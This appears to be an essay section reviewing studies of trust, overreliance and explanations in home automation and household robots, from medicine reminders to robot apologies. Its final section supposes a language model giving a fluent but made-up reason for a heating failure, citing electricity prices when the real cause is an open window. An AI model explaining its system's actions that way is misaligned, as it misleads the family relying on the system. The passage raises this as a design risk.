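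### Medicine reminders

Older people may be more likely to follow faulty automation. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* (Ho, Kiff and colleagues) reviews several studies in which older adults trusted automated advice more than younger ones did. In one, a computer told participants which medicines to take, when, and in what dose, but sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong amount. Older participants trusted the computer more and made more mistakes of both kinds. This happened often even when the computer was right only 67.5 percent of the time.

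The older participants monitored the computer no less than the younger ones, so inattention does not seem to explain the age differences in overreliance. Ho and colleagues think memory and workload matter more. Someone who can't keep her list of medicines in mind has nothing to compare a reminder with, and checking it becomes another task. The age differences appeared in studies where people had a lot to do at once. If this account is right, a long explanation could worsen overreliance by adding to the workload. A reminder that shows the prescription label next to the dose would probably be better, since the person could compare the two without remembering either.

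Ho and colleagues also describe a field test of a system made by Honeywell, their employer. From March to July 2003, the system monitored eleven older people's homes and phoned them if they seemed to have forgotten their medicine. One woman took a pill half an hour early, which was one minute outside the period the system allowed, so it reminded her to take the pill. The system had worked as designed, but to her it was wrong. A message such as "No pill recorded since 8:30" would have shown her that the system had not counted the pill she took earlier. Without that message, a more trusting person might have taken a second dose.

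Several people disliked the phone calls so much that, to avoid them, they opened the pill container on time without taking anything, sometimes for good reasons. One of them also used the system's report to check whether she had taken her pill, but the report showed only that she had opened the container. Wording such as "container opened at 9:02" would help, because it is harder to mistake for proof that she took the pill than "medicine taken".

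Ho and colleagues argue that it may be best to make systems for older users as reliable as possible, because these users relied too much even on poor ones. Designers usually worry that near-perfect automation makes people complacent. The argument seems sensible, but the evidence comes from only a handful of experiments and one small field test. It is also about twenty years old, and many people now reaching old age have used computers for decades.

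#### When a robot contradicts someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested a similar conflict online in *Who Should I Believe?*. They showed 176 people a video in which a household robot tells its user at 4 pm that it is time for her medicine, but she remembers the time as 5 pm. In one version, the robot just repeats its information. In the other, it mentions an iPad and the family's shared account, and explains that its latest schedule gives 4 pm. Participants then decided what they would do in the user's place.

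Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68 percent followed the robot. They included 63 percent of those given the explanation and 73 percent of those not given it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanation did change whom people blamed. Half of those without it thought the most likely cause was the user's own mistake, such as a lapse of memory, compared with 22 percent of those who had it. The share who suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information was 5 percent without the explanation and 35 percent with it.

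Wang and colleagues regard this as a tendency towards overtrust. But the video did not establish which time was right, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. People who suspected a fault or another person's interference often followed the robot anyway, which is more worrying. In a real home, the explanation might be most useful for telling the user whom to ask. The change could have come from a partner who had just spoken to the doctor, or from a child playing with the iPad. Wang and colleagues also warn that an abusive partner could deliberately alter such a schedule.

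### Following a robot's odd requests

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, studied whether people would follow a robot's requests when they made little sense. They invited 40 people to a house that their university uses for robot research. The robot worked properly for some participants and behaved erratically for others. It then asked them to do things such as throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot and log into someone's password-protected laptop.

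People who had seen the robot behave erratically rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this had little effect on whether they did what it asked. Whether they could undo the effects of a request significantly influenced their compliance. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives an overall compliance rate of 89.4 percent but does not explain how the researchers counted it. A later paper, *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), reports only that more than half followed requests such as the one about the orange juice.

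These figures probably overstate how much people would trust a robot in their own homes. Participants knew that the house belonged to researchers. They could reasonably assume that the letters were props and that nobody would let them do real damage, so they may have been trusting the university as much as the robot.

People were more cautious in an experiment at Harvard, where a robot asked passers-by to let it into student residences. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, people on their own let it in in 19 percent of trials, while groups did in 71 percent. Passers-by may not behave like a family at home, but the difference is a reason not to assume that several people in a house will check a robot more carefully than one would. Each may think that another would object if something were wrong.

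### Helping a robot that is stuck

When a household robot stops in the middle of a task, the person who has to help it usually knows nothing about robots. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied what that person would need to know. Online participants watched a simulated robot try to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden, out of reach or too close to other objects. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy.

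After six failures without any explanation, they saw twelve more. One group still received no explanation. The other four received different amounts of information, as in this example of a hidden object:

| Type of explanation | What it conveyed |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because something hid it from view |
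| Failed action and history | It had finished scanning the area but could not find the object |
| All three | It had finished scanning but could not find the object because something hid it from view |

Context helped people identify the cause, and those who received it chose the right remedy more often than those given no explanation. On its own, "could not find the object" leaves open whether to fetch more milk or move the cereal box in front of it. History helped too, probably because it showed how far the robot had got. Das and colleagues conclude that explanations should include both context and history. The full explanation was especially useful for internal faults, which people could not see.

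The evidence is stronger for identifying causes than for choosing remedies, where some of the differences could be due to chance. The main analysis included only 70 people, in groups of 13 to 15, and the researchers did not report a clear advantage of the full explanation over context alone. Participants also received a score after each failure, so they could learn which answers were right. A person at home gets similar feedback from seeing whether the robot starts moving again.

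Das and colleagues then trained a program to write the full explanation from the robot's own data. In an office it had not seen before, the program got about 82 percent of its statements right on average. In a second test with another 41 people, those who read the program's explanations identified causes about as well as those who read the researchers' own. But the program tended to confuse objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others. That mistake would lead someone to push the milk towards the robot when she should have moved the jar next to the milk. She would lose only a minute, because she could see at once that the robot was still stuck.

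### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers often want a robot to regain people's trust after it makes a mistake. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), participants made a meal with different versions of a robot that handed them eggs. One version could speak and show facial expressions. After a failed handover, it apologised, looked sad and said it would try another method. The University of Bristol reports that most participants preferred this version to a more efficient one that made fewer errors, although the task took 50 percent longer with the expressive one.

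Telling people about the new method was useful because they could hold their hands differently, but they could not learn from the sad face how the next egg would arrive. Friendly behaviour may even mislead people. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated polite voice systems as more accurate than impolite ones when the opposite was true. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), whose subtitle ends "I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", is a laboratory study of whether an attentive robot gains trust.

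People seem to like it when a robot admits a mistake. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84 percent of participants reported more trust in a robot that did so, but 55 percent were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes than of a person's.

Trust repair may also work less well each time. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people (240, according to Innovation Toronto) work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four strategies fully restored trust after three mistakes and three attempts at repair, according to the University of Michigan, where the researchers work. Esterwood concludes that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain trust, because people may otherwise never give it another chance. People may be more patient with a home robot they bought themselves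 than with the robot co-worker in this experiment, or less patient if somebody else bought it.

It is not always desirable for trust to recover fully. A person who has seen a robot drop three glasses should trust it less with glasses, and an apology that persuaded her otherwise would leave her worse off. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in an automated aid even when the aid did not deserve it. An explanation is more useful if it limits the loss of trust to the tasks the robot does badly. If the robot says "I can't grip wet glasses" and this is true, she can keep using it for plates and dry the glasses herself.

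Studies of trust after robot errors rarely last long enough to show what happens in a household. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* collected responses from 154 people who followed an interactive story, but only six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while they bathed or fed participants, such as tilting a spoon away from the person's mouth. These are realistic tasks for a care robot, but each person had only nine trials, and the experimenters could stop the robot. Someone who depends on such a robot for every meal may be unable to stop using it, even if they trust it very little.

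### Adding a language model

Ho and colleagues thought that the speech systems of their time could not handle complex conversations with older adults. A language model can, so the manager's father could ask why the house is still cold, then follow up with something a fixed message doesn't cover, such as whether the bedroom will be warm by ten.

But a fluent answer may not be faithful to what the system did. A conventional heating system can look up the rule that blocked a request. A language model without access to that record may produce a plausible reason instead. It might cite the price of electricity when the real cause is an open window, and the father would then wait until 7 pm and still have no heat. A safer design would give the model the record, have it restate only what the record contains in plain words, and let the father or his daughter see the original entry.

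Studies of simpler systems do not show how a family would use explanations that a language model writes as it goes along. Yang and Newman's thermostat did not hold conversations, Wang and colleagues' robot followed a script, and Das and colleagues' program could describe only six kinds of failure. Family members might gain more confidence than understanding from a language model's explanations, as Hong and Roth's volunteers did, and people at home have less time to notice the difference.

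A shared assistant also has to consider who is asking. The manager may want to know that the heating came on at 3 pm because her teenage son was home from school early. A visitor who asks why the heating is on doesn't need to know who is usually in the house, or when it is empty. "The heating is on because someone is at home" would be a true and sufficient answer.
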